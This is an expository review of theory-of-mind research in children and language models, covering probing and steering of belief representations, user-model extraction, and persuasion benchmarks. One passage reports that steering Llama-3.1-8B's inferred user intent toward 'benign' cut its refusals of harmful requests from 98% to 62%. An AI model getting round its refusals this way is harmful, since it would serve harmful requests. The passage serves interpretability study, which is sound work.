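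The ignorance task also demands more of the child, who has seen inside the container and has to set that knowledge aside, whereas in the differing-beliefs task the child doesn't know who is right. A child could therefore understand knowledge first and still pass the tasks in the Western order. The scale can't show which concept is more basic, and differences between countries make it unlikely that all of the later steps follow a fixed biological sequence.

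Children pass false-belief tasks earlier in some countries than in others. In Wellman and colleagues' meta-analysis, which compared children of the same age, the odds of a correct answer were 2.27 times as high in Australia as in the United States, and 1.48 times as high in the United States as in Japan. Performance improved with age in a similar way across countries.

### One system could produce the same order

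Children might understand other people's desires before their beliefs because they represent the two separately and the ability to represent desires develops earlier. Or they might use a single system for both and find beliefs harder to reason about. Most children can add before they can multiply, but this alone doesn't show that the brain has separate systems for addition and multiplication.

Leslie and colleagues describe how one process could lead children to understand desires before beliefs. In their account, children normally assume that beliefs are true and have to override this assumption to attribute a false one. They make no such assumption about desires. In one of the experiments, every three-year-old who could predict avoidance when the character's belief was true still failed the standard false-belief task. Leslie and colleagues suggest that both tasks require children to switch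 attention, but that switching takes more effort for a belief.

Practice may also help explain why children understand differing preferences before false beliefs. A two-year-old meets people with different preferences at almost every meal. False beliefs that change what someone does are much rarer, and the child often can't tell that a false belief was the cause. Even a learner that didn't represent goals and beliefs separately would probably get the common cases right first, just as the network trained on simulated pedestrians learned far more about their preferences than about their mistaken beliefs.

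Stronger evidence that children represent desires and beliefs separately would come from finding some children who fail only the belief stories and others who fail only the desire stories. Wellman and Woolley found nine children who passed all the desire stories but not all the belief stories, and only one who did the reverse. We would expect this pattern if belief stories are simply harder. If many children could predict from beliefs but not from desires, a difference in difficulty could not explain both groups.

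Another approach is to test each child on every combination of several goals and several beliefs, with enough boxes that different mistakes lead to different answers. In the kitten story, a child who ignores the girl's belief and a child who ignores her goal both choose the empty box. With four boxes, the girl might want to put the fish as far from the kitten as possible. A child who ignored her belief would then choose the box farthest from the kitten's real location, and a child who ignored her goal would choose the box where she thinks the kitten is. Children who made each mistake on different occasions would at least show that they can use either input without the other.

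## How language models keep a character's beliefs apart from the facts

Researchers who study children have to work from answers, gestures and glances. With a language model, they can also record and edit the activations behind each answer. Most of the experiments use very short stories, such as this one:

*Maya fills a jar with tea and leaves the kitchen. While she is out, Tom empties the jar and fills it with coffee.*

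A capable model answers "tea" when asked what Maya thinks is in the jar, and "coffee" when asked what is really in it. Both words appear in the story, so the model only has to match each question with the right one. To do this reliably, it has to represent in some way that Maya believes the jar contains tea and that the jar actually contains coffee.

### Probes for a character's beliefs

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for a representation of a character's beliefs separate from the facts in Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In one story from their test set, BigToM, a barista fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while the barista either watches or doesn't. A statement about the pitcher's contents follows the story. Zhu and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether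 the statement was true and another to predict whether the barista would think so. If the barista didn't see the swap and the statement is "the pitcher contains oat milk", the first probe should output "false" and the second "true".

They trained these probes on each of the model's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict what the character believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy.

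Zhu and colleagues then *steered* the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations while it answered. Steering towards "the character thinks this is true" made almost no difference. Steering towards "the character believes this, but it is false" worked better. Accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 33% to 66%, but accuracy on stories where the character was right fell from 95% to 85%. Some of that fall came from unusable answers. Steering may also have made the model more likely to treat any character as mistaken, whatever the character had seen.

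Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended this work to 12 models from the Llama 2 and Pythia families. Probes could read the facts from all of them, with 95% accuracy even in a 70-million-parameter model. Characters' beliefs were harder to read, with accuracy reaching about 80% in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and about 60% in a Pythia model of similar size trained on much less text. Fine-tuning for conversation raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but hardly at all in the 70-billion-parameter one.

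Bortoletto and colleagues trained control probes on shuffled labels, and these did no better than chance. The main probes kept most of their accuracy when the researchers reduced the activations to far fewer dimensions. So the probes for the Llama models, at least, were detecting real information about the character's belief. The Pythia probes were too inaccurate for the comparison to mean much.

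Small changes to the prompt made the character's beliefs harder for probes to detect. Accuracy generally fell when the researchers put ten random tokens (words or pieces of words) before the statement, or added a statement from an unrelated story. It also fell when they specified that the statement was about the end of the story, although they had expected this to help. Telling the model what the character believed at the start did help. Probes for the facts stayed at around 95% accuracy or above throughout.

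Bortoletto and colleagues also found a steering vector that improved the models' answers. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the share of stories answered correctly in both their true-belief and false-belief versions rose from 47% to 91%, so the vector can't simply have made every character seem mistaken. But the researchers built it from the difference between right and wrong answers, so it may partly have helped the model answer questions correctly in general. Accuracy also rose on control stories in which the event changed nothing relevant, which fits this explanation.

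The approach also works on video. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed models short films of characters moving between rooms, where closed doors could block their view. Probes on some attention heads could distinguish what a character had reason to believe from what an all-seeing viewer would know.

### Answers that break easily

The models' answers are also fragile. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the psychologist Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new false-belief tasks so that models could not have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) showed that changes that would hardly trouble a person could make models fail.

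In one of Ullman's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. According to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to the answer that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate. The same error with Maya would be to predict that she expects tea even though she watched Tom refill the jar.

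In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story one step at a time to find out why models fail. The models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model that can represent beliefs well can still make this mistake if it infers the wrong belief.

Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory of Mind*, wrote a program that searches for stories on which models fail. The characters in these stories enter and leave rooms, move objects and tell one another things. On the stories the program selected, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right 0% of the time. Because the program selected for failures, these figures do not estimate how often the models fail on ordinary stories. Sclar and colleagues attribute many of the errors to models failing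 to track what has happened in the story, which a model must do before it can work out what each character knows.

More recent models do better. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, in case newer models had seen the originals in training. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as GPT-5, handled the changes more consistently. De Haan and colleagues think these models find the solution more reliably, but doubt that the models have acquired a new kind of ability.

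*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that leading models still score below humans on harder tests, which have more events, more characters or dialogue. It proposes checking the model's record of events first. If the errors then disappear, the test mostly measured how well the model follows a story. *OSCToM* (2026) finds that tracking changing beliefs is also still difficult in adversarial or socially complex stories. Both papers appeared in the first half of 2026, and stronger models have come out since. People also fail some of the altered stories.

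Three groups have traced how language models reach correct answers about stories, to find out whether the models track beliefs with a general method or a collection of shortcuts.

### Looking back at what a character did

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, each character fills a separate container, so Maya's story has to change slightly. Maya fills a jar with tea, Tom fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Maya believes the jar contains. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model answers it in four steps:

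1. As it reads, the model labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Maya, the jar and the tea are "first", while Tom, the cup and the coffee are "second".
2. At the word "tea", the model stores the labels for Maya and the jar alongside the tea's own label.
3. When the question mentions Maya and the jar, the model copies their labels to the last position in the text. Attention heads match these with the labels stored at "tea" and bring back the tea's label, "first drink".
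4. The model uses that label to find and fetch the word "tea" itself.

The last two steps are both *lookbacks*, in which the model matches a label at the end of the text with a copy stored earlier and retrieves the information next to that copy. Because the model processes the story before the question, labelling the story's contents and retrieving them later means it does not have to prepare an answer to every possible question.

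To test this account, the researchers ran the model on a second story with the same question, but with the order reversed and new drinks. Tom fills a cup with water, and then Maya fills a jar with milk, so the answer is "milk", the second drink. They copied the activations at the last position from this run into the model's run on the original story. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "milk" in all 80 cases, so by then those activations encoded the drink itself.

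When the researchers copied the activations between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "coffee". That is the wrong answer to both stories, but coffee is the second drink in the original one. The copied activations must therefore have carried the label "second", which the model then used to look up a drink in the original story. A model that had only memorised answers probably would not behave like this.

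If the story says that Maya can see Tom, she should also know what is in the cup. The model appears to handle this with another lookback, attaching a label to the sentence about who can see whom (the visibility sentence) and later using that label to retrieve information about the person being watched. Prakash and colleagues changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink by copying in activations from a version of the story where the character could see. Copying only the activations at the visibility sentence worked in layers 10–23, and copying only those at the question and answer worked after layer 31. In between, they had to copy both, as we would expect if the model was matching one with the other. They could not establish exactly what information the model retrieves, because their stories had only two characters.

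In these stories, nobody refills a container, so no character has a false belief about what is inside. A character who did not see the container being filled does not know its contents, and the correct answer is "unknown". The main experiments therefore show how the model tracks who knows what, which is easier than tracking false beliefs. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM stories, which do include false beliefs.

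### A shared slot and a switch

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied beliefs that conflict with the facts. Many of their prompts state both the belief and the fact, as in "Maya believes the jar holds tea. In reality it holds coffee", but with coloured cups instead of drinks. They tested Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and several versions of Qwen2.5.

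Their method searches a model's activations for a small set of directions that control the answer. Suppose Maya believes the jar holds tea in one prompt and milk in another. If copying the activations along only those directions from the second prompt to the first changes the answer to "milk", the directions encode the value the model will report.

Steele and colleagues found such directions using questions about beliefs, and the directions worked 89–95% as well on questions about the facts. Directions found using factual questions also controlled answers about beliefs, and were 85% as effective in OLMo-2. The model seems to store "tea" and "coffee" in the same format, which the researchers call a *value slot*. These directions do not encode whether a value is somebody's belief or a fact.

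A probe alone would have been misleading here. In one version of Qwen2.5, a probe at the colour word still classified with 100% accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality.

The model selects between belief and fact when it reaches the question. If the prompt continues "The jar holds…", the models usually give the true value, coffee. Steele and colleagues took activations from an unrelated text about someone's belief that a different object had a different colour, and inserted a small part of them at the end of this kind of question. In the jar story, this would be like inserting activations from "Ben believes the bottle holds milk". In every case, the answer changed to the belief stated in the model's own prompt, the equivalent of "tea". If the inserted activations had carried a value, the answer would have been the equivalent of "milk". A similar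 insertion from a text about reality switched belief questions to the true value.

Steele and colleagues call the part that makes this choice a *router*. They found one router for belief and another for reality, and using the wrong one had at most 28% of the normal effect. They also removed each router from otherwise unedited runs, which showed that the models depend on them. OLMo-2's accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to 0% without the belief router, and its accuracy on factual questions fell from 100% to 2% without the reality router. Removing random directions instead changed almost nothing.

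Maya's original story never says what she believes, so the model has to infer it from what she saw. Steele and colleagues also tested inferred beliefs, using prompts in which a character sees one person paint a cup but does not see another person do so. Directions that controlled stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, with 74–97% of their usual effect in models not fine-tuned for conversation. Changing which painter the character saw changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases, but adding or altering a sentence about who could see what almost never changed a stated belief. The model thus seems to take an extra step to put inferred beliefs in the same slot, and Steele and colleagues think this step is the lookback.

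One of their checks failed in the Qwen models. Inserting the belief activations into a question already about a belief should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some answers. The researchers suspect that the inserted activations were slightly unlike any the model would normally produce. Another limitation is that the prompts came from only a few templates.

The same group looked beyond beliefs in a second paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026). A cup can be blue in reality and green in a painting, a dream, a film or the past. Directions that switched between reality and one of these contexts also switched between reality and the others, with a transfer score of 0.71–0.89 depending on the model. The results for belief were similar to those for the other contexts. However, the models in the second study had only about 3 billion parameters, and the first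 paper found that models of that size could not reliably keep beliefs and facts apart.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

A photograph of the jar taken before Tom refilled it still shows the tea. The photograph is out of date in much the same way as Maya's belief, although it doesn't depend on anyone believing anything. In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, and the copy keeps its old contents when someone changes the original. With `b = a`, `b` is another name for the same list and changes along with it.

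In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) compared how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct handles these three cases. For each attention head in turn, they copied its output from one prompt into a matched prompt and measured how far the answer shifted. Each comparison produced 1,920 scores, one per head.

Some comparisons used pairs of prompts with the same correct answer. In one story, the jar's contents change from tea to coffee while Maya is away. In the other, they change from coffee to tea while she watches. Maya thinks the jar contains tea in both stories, but she is wrong only in the first. If an attention head signals that her belief is out of date, moving its output from the first story to the second should shift the answer towards the old drink, coffee. Other pairs changed the correct answer but not whether her belief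 was out of date.

The heads that responded to an out-of-date belief were mostly in layers 29–35 of the model's 48. Those that responded to a change of answer were later, in layers 36–46, and the heads' scores for the two changes had a correlation of only 0.21. When Sahin and colleagues made both changes at once, the scores were close to the sums of the separate scores, with a correlation of 0.98. They found the same pattern in a second model, Gemma-2-27B-it. In their account, the earlier *divergence heads* detect that a representation no longer matches the world, and the later *retrieval heads* retrieve the answer.

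Largely the same heads detected divergence in all three tasks. Their scores correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.87 between beliefs and Python, and 0.85 between photographs and Python. To see whether the heads also used the same signal, the researchers steered 22 of them with directions taken from each task. The table compares each direction's effect on a task with the effect of that task's own direction.

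| Direction taken from | Effect on beliefs | Effect on photographs | Effect on Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python | 75% | 23% | 100% |

A direction taken from photographs worked on questions about beliefs at least as well as one taken from beliefs. The Python direction also worked well on the belief questions, but it had only 23% of the full effect on photographs. The tasks therefore share part of the signal, and each probably has some signal specific to it.

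In a separate experiment, Sahin and colleagues tested whether the divergence signal tells the retrieval heads where to look. They took the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories just before the main group of retrieval heads. Subtracting it from false-belief stories made these heads attend more to the object's current location than to its old one, and adding it to true-belief stories did the reverse. The effect on the model's answers was much weaker:

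| Edit | Correct on false-belief stories | Correct on true-belief stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 92.9% |
| Divergence direction subtracted or added | 94.2% | 64.4% |
| Random direction | 94.7% | 85.8% |
| Direction from shuffled labels | 92.0% | 78.2% |

Adding the signal led the model to treat some well-informed characters as mistaken. Subtracting it barely changed the answers about mistaken characters, and the shuffled-label control disrupted them slightly more. By this point, the model must have other information that favours the old location. The edit was four times as large as the normal difference between the two kinds of story, and with stronger edits, many of the model's answers named neither location.

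Sahin and colleagues conclude that the model solves these tasks with general-purpose parts. The researchers searched for what the tasks have in common, so their experiments don't rule out additional parts that deal only with beliefs. In the stories about beliefs and photographs, the out-of-date answer was also always mentioned first, so a model could rely on the order of the answers instead of on which one was out of date. The researchers could separate the two only in the Python task, where the divergence heads tracked whether the list was a copy, not where the answer appeared in the text.

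### Whether these are the same mechanism

On all three accounts, the model keeps both "tea" and "coffee" available and uses the question to decide which to retrieve, rather than maintaining a separate copy of the world for Maya. In all three, the activations it uses to make this choice don't contain the answer. Prakash and colleagues could transfer the label "second" without transferring a drink, and Steele and colleagues could transfer "belief" without transferring a colour.

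The divergence signal and the lookback may be two parts of one process. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the signal determines whether the model uses the old value or the current one, and that a lookback then fetches that value. For Maya, the signal would select the old contents, and the lookback would fetch the word "tea".

How the router relates to the lookback is less clear. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* describes them as two stages of one mechanism and cites the group's paper on belief as having shown this. But in that paper, Steele and colleagues say only that the router may be close to the label the model uses for its search. To test this, they would need to intervene on the matching step inside the attention heads.

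The router and the divergence signal are harder to reconcile. Steele and colleagues found separate routers for belief and reality, and neither worked well in place of the other. Sahin and colleagues could shift the model's preference toward the belief or toward reality by adding or subtracting a single direction, which looks more like one mechanism with two settings. The difference might come from the prompts, since Steele and colleagues stated the belief in their router experiments, while Sahin and colleagues left the model to infer it. It might also come from the models, since most of the router results are from models not fine-tuned for conversation.

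Another gap concerns whose belief is out of date. Suppose Maya missed the change but Ben saw it. A signal that shows only that something is out of date would be the same for both of them. The lookback account includes a label for each character, so it can in principle keep them apart. Sahin and colleagues did not test stories in which two characters have different beliefs about the same thing, and they list this as future work. An AI agent predicting the behaviour of several managers would need to track what each one knows, because one may know about a missing test when another doesn't.

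All three groups have results for some version of Qwen2.5-14B, so a direct comparison should be possible. Researchers could remove the belief router and see whether the divergence heads still affect the answer, or remove the divergence signal and see whether the lookback fetches the wrong drink. They could also run these tests on the kinds of stories Sclar and colleagues' program generates. Researchers identified the mechanisms using simple stories that the models usually answer correctly, so they do not yet know which part breaks when a model fails.

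### Stories in which the goal never changes

These experiments concern beliefs, only one of the two inputs needed to predict behaviour. Steele and colleagues' prompts give the characters no goals. Prakash and colleagues mention filling an order in their prompts but ask only what a container holds. In one story, Sahin and colleagues ask where Alice would go to find a food truck, which is a question about an action. But Alice wants tacos in every version, so a model can treat the question as asking where she thinks the truck is.

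Even with a fixed goal, older models were much worse at predicting what a mistaken character would do than at saying what the character believed. Zhu and colleagues list the following scores for BigToM stories with a false belief:

| Model | Correct about the belief | Correct about the action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 19% |
| Claude 2 | 75% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 81% |

When the character's belief was true, all three models predicted the action correctly at least 95% of the time. They apparently used the facts to predict what the character would do, even in many cases where they could identify that the character believed something else. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* gives an example in which Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps and walks to the till. Models correctly identify that she doesn't know about the mould, but often predict that she will report it instead of paying.

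Zhu and colleagues found some overlap between the two tasks inside Mistral-7B. Steering the model with a direction taken from questions about beliefs raised its accuracy in predicting the actions of mistaken characters from 30% to 40%. This is some evidence that the model uses a shared representation of belief for both tasks, but most of these predictions were still wrong.

A test of both inputs would have to vary Maya's goal as well as her belief. When she believes the jar contains tea, although it now contains coffee, she should go to the jar if she wants tea and make a fresh pot if she wants coffee. A model that relied on the jar's actual contents would get both predictions wrong, and one that ignored her goal would predict the same action each time. Researchers could then edit the model's representation of her belief and check that the prediction changes correctly for each goal. They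 would have to find where the model represents her goal before they could edit that too.

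## How language models represent what users want and know

A story about Maya and her jar includes what she saw, but users seldom spell out what they want or believe. A model that represents either has to infer it from what they write. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) gave a reason to expect models to learn to do this, even though they are trained to predict the next word.

### The author behind the text

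In Andreas's account, a writer's beliefs and desires together produce an intention to communicate something, and the intention produces the text:

beliefs + desires → intention → text

Different writers continue the same opening in different ways, so a language model trained only on text will predict the next word better if it can infer what sort of person is writing. Andreas imagines an unfinished sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes they are, but to continue the sentence well, a model has to predict what a believer would say next.

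Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect the models' output much as the actual beliefs, desires and intentions would affect the writer's. To show how this could happen, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. The first kind believes one set of statements, the second believes a different set, and the third believes both sets, even though they contradict each other in places. Each article lists ten statements by a single unnamed author.

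Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A probe could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's activations partway through an article. Andreas then started the network from its average state for the first kind of author, and it produced statements that fitted that author's beliefs 89% of the time.

These authors differ only in their beliefs. They all have the same goal, to list those beliefs, so the experiment can't show whether a network would represent beliefs and goals separately. As evidence about goals, Andreas cites a study by Lin and colleagues, who asked models questions that people on the internet usually answer wrongly. When the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully and wanted to be truthful, the share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58%. But the prompt may have changed the beliefs that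 the model attributed to the writer as well as the goal, because a careful professor also knows more than most people.

Andreas suggests a way to distinguish beliefs from desires inside a network. A belief should carry a lot of information about the agent's observations, while a desire should be independent of them but still help predict its actions. The Professor Smith result comes from changing a prompt, so it doesn't show whether the model contains anything that fits either description.

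Andreas also cites a study that did look inside a network. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive. Fixing the neuron's value made the network write positive or negative reviews. This is evidence that the network represents a reviewer's intention, but that intention combines an opinion of the product with a wish to share it. Andreas describes all of these findings as narrow slices, not general representations of beliefs or desires.

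### Reading and rewriting a user model

What a language model represents internally about the person it is talking to is its *user model*. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, developed a way to compress a user model into a short list of numbers that researchers can both read and rewrite. It works in four steps:

1. The language model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user is acting in good faith. The questions cover 13 attributes, including gender, income, emotional state and trust in AI. The researchers vary the wording and the order of the options, then average the model's answers.
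2. They take the model's activations at the end of the conversation, a list of 4,096 numbers, and use a learned map to compress them into 128 numbers, the *user vector*.
3. A second copy of the model receives the questions but not the conversation. Another learned map adds the user vector to its activations.
4. The researchers adjust the two maps, leaving the model itself unchanged, until the second copy's answers match those of the first.

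The second copy is not given the conversation, so anything it gets right about the user must have come through the 128 numbers. The method is meant to recover the model's picture of the user, accurate or not, so nobody needs to know who the users really are.

Probes could read the attributes from the user vector nearly as well as from the full activations, with an average F1 of 0.67 against 0.70 in Llama-3.1-8B. To change an attribute such as income, Holmov and colleagues averaged the vectors of users the model had classed as low-income and those it had classed as middle-income, then added the difference to the model's activations. They measured the *flip rate*, which is how often such an edit changed the model's answer about the user, and compared it with the rates for the same kind of edit made directly to the full activations and for random edits.

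| Flip rate | Edit through the user vector | Edit of the full activations | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector gave better control in all three models, though by much less in Qwen3 than in Llama.

### An edit that changes several things at once

In Llama-3.1-8B, an edit aimed at one attribute also changed the answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time. Some of these changes could reflect sensible inference, since a friendly user is less likely to mean harm. But an edit meant to change only the user's goal will also change several other attributes, so these edits can't show that the goal is a separate input.

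The leakage is worst among four attributes of the user, which are intent (benign or adversarial), trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors, and style of interaction. In all three models, the directions for changing these four nearly coincide, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical directions. This matters for goals and beliefs because intent is a goal, and trust in AI is the closest of the 13 attributes to a belief, roughly the belief that an AI's answers are reliable. None of the 13 is a belief about a particular fact, such as whether a test passed.

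The conversations Holmov and colleagues used may be partly responsible. The researchers combined about 27,000 ordinary chats with 31,000 adversarial prompts written to get models to misbehave. If the adversarial prompts tend to look hostile and distrustful, the direction for each of the four attributes may mostly reflect the difference between the two collections. Data with many friendly, trusting users who mean harm and many rude, suspicious users who don't would show whether the models can represent the attributes separately.

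Holmov and colleagues also tested whether the user model affects what Llama-3.1-8B agrees to do. The model refused 98% of a standard set of harmful requests. Shifting the user's inferred intent towards "benign" lowered this to 62%, although the requests were identical. Random edits of the same size lowered it to 87%, as did changing the user's inferred gender. About 25 points of the 36-point drop therefore seem specific to the intent direction.

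The researchers conclude that refusal depends partly on who the model represents as asking. That is plausible, but the four directions nearly coincide, so the cause could be greater apparent trust or friendliness rather than better intent. The edit could also have made the request itself look less harmful, whoever sent it, because the edit's direction comes partly from comparing harmful prompts with ordinary ones. Researchers could test this by training a probe for the request's harmfulness and checking whether the edit changes the probe's output.

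They also found that probes trained on prompts containing a statement about the user, such as "I don't have much money", transferred poorly to natural conversations. Many earlier studies used such prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes had an F1 of 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations, not far above the chance level of 0.34. A model may therefore represent what users say about themselves differently from what it has to infer. The same could be true of users' beliefs, which people often reveal without stating them.

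### Knowing what the user wants and not acting on it

A model can represent a goal correctly and still not act on it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied users who share something they have made. In one pair of messages, one user says they are proud of their birdhouse and don't usually share their work, while the other asks for blunt criticism. Both then present the birdhouse in the same words.

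Kwon trained probes on activations from just before the model replied. In all six models tested, the probes identified which user wanted criticism with 100% accuracy, even when the request used phrasing absent from the probes' training data. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. When the user never stated a preference but mentioned that the object was a present for their mother or was going into a portfolio, the probes were still 87–95% accurate. The word-count classifier reached 65% in these cases, so word choice may explain some of the probes' accuracy.

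Three of the models often offered feedback when users only wanted to share something they were proud of. They withheld it 57–65% of the time, compared with 82–93% for the other three. Adding a direction associated with the user's intent to the first three models' activations raised their rates to 85–98%.

In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe could decode the user's intent perfectly at layer 24, but editing the activations there hardly affected the replies. Editing them at layer 28 completely removed the unwanted feedback. Kwon concludes that the model represents what the user wants several layers before that representation affects the reply.

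The link between the two is less certain than this suggests. Kwon's first attempt at steering, which used the average difference between the two groups at layer 24, tended to produce more unwanted feedback. The edit worked only after Kwon changed both the layer and how the direction was calculated, so the direction that controls the reply may not be the one that represented the intent earlier. Kwon also acknowledges that the same delay may occur for features that models do act on. An offer of feedback isn't always a mistake, since a kind friend might admire the birdhouse and still mention the loose roof.

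The edit also failed for a third kind of intent, whether a user with a problem wanted sympathy or a solution. Probes predicted which one the user wanted with 71–86% accuracy, but steering along the learned direction had no more effect than steering along random ones.

### From what someone knows to what they will do

Models also often identify a person's belief correctly but fail to use it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone is unaware of an important fact, including the one about Mary and the mouldy crisps. Each story comes with three questions: whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, once she has paid, whether paying was reasonable. Guessing would give 50% on each.

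| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether the action was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 nearly always identified that the person didn't know the fact, but it mispredicted what they would do in more than a third of the stories. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance. Its reasoning focused on the danger and did not mention whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

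Reminding the models of their own answers to the first question raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in predicting actions from 67% to 97%, and GPT-4o's from 50% to 83%. GPT-4o also became more accurate at judging whether the action was reasonable, but only reached 42%. These models can usually predict an action from a belief when the prompt states the belief, but without a reminder they often don't use it.

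Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found an even larger gap in the small model Llama-3.1-8B. It correctly identified what the person knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted what they would do only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy on actions to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a related question raised it further, to 69.7%. Showing the model an answered question about the same kind of situation raised accuracy on actions to 66.0% but lowered accuracy on whether the actions were reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues conclude that much of the gap can be closed, though the remaining errors may or may not reflect a missing ability.

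These scores can't show whether a model lacks a representation of Mary's ignorance that it could use for both questions, or has one but often fails to use it. Part of the gap may also come from the stories, because mentioning mould leads readers to expect it to matter. But people answer the three questions more consistently than models do, so the stories are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

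A model could score highly on these stories without combining goals with beliefs. The main character never knows the important fact and always has an ordinary goal, such as buying a snack, so a model that always chose the action of someone unaware of that fact would predict every action correctly.

### Separate scores for desires and beliefs

*PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) scored models separately on desires and beliefs, using 525 dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another. In one, Bob wants Alice to come on a tour of a botanical garden, but she would rather go shopping.

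| | Bob's desire | Bob's belief | Alice's desire | Alice's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 89% | 50% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 97% | 84% | 69% | 84% |
| Humans | 100% | 92% | 85% | 88% |

The columns give the averages for everyone in Bob's or Alice's role. The persuader's desire is easy to identify because it never changes. The other person's desire shifts during the conversation, and GPT-4o answered every question about it correctly in 19% of dialogues, compared with 61% for humans. The models date from 2024, and the human scores come from three graduate students, so both figures are weak evidence of the gap today.

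The "belief" and "desire" questions don't separate beliefs from desires, so they don't show that models understand beliefs better than changing desires. The "belief" questions ask about one speaker's view of the other's attitude, such as Alice's impression that Bob is enthusiastic. The question about Alice's "desire" asks whether she is likely to join the tour. She becomes more willing as Bob tells her about the rare flowers, possibly because her beliefs about the tour have changed while what she enjoys has stayed the same. In the expected-value formula, her willingness corresponds to the value of an action, which depends on both her goals and her beliefs.

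Yu and colleagues also asked models to predict the persuader's next move. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time, and humans 87%. They don't report whether a model that misjudged Alice's desire also made the corresponding mistake about Bob's next move. Such a pattern would be some evidence that the model bases its predictions on its answers about mental states.

### Persuading someone whose mind is hidden

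Persuasion is a harder test when success requires using both what the other person values and what that person knows. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) built a game with this requirement in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* They use *planning theory of mind* to mean the ability to work out how to change someone's mental states so that the person acts in a particular way.

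In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, and the target may like, dislike or not care about each one. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The persuader can't lie, and to win has to reveal two particular effects of the four the target doesn't know. A persuader who reveals all four loses, because the target then prefers a different proposal.

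The target is a simple program that always chooses the proposal that best fits its values and information. It accepts everything it is told as true, and it describes its values and knowledge truthfully, but only if the persuader asks.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues had humans and OpenAI's o1-preview each play the persuader in a game. When the persuader could see the target's values and knowledge on the screen, o1-preview won 78% of games and humans won 22%. When this information was hidden, o1-preview won 18% and humans won 29%. The researchers then tested o3, a later OpenAI model. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that o3 won 65% of games when the information was visible and 6% when it was hidden. A persuader who reveals effects at random wins up to about 7.5% of games.

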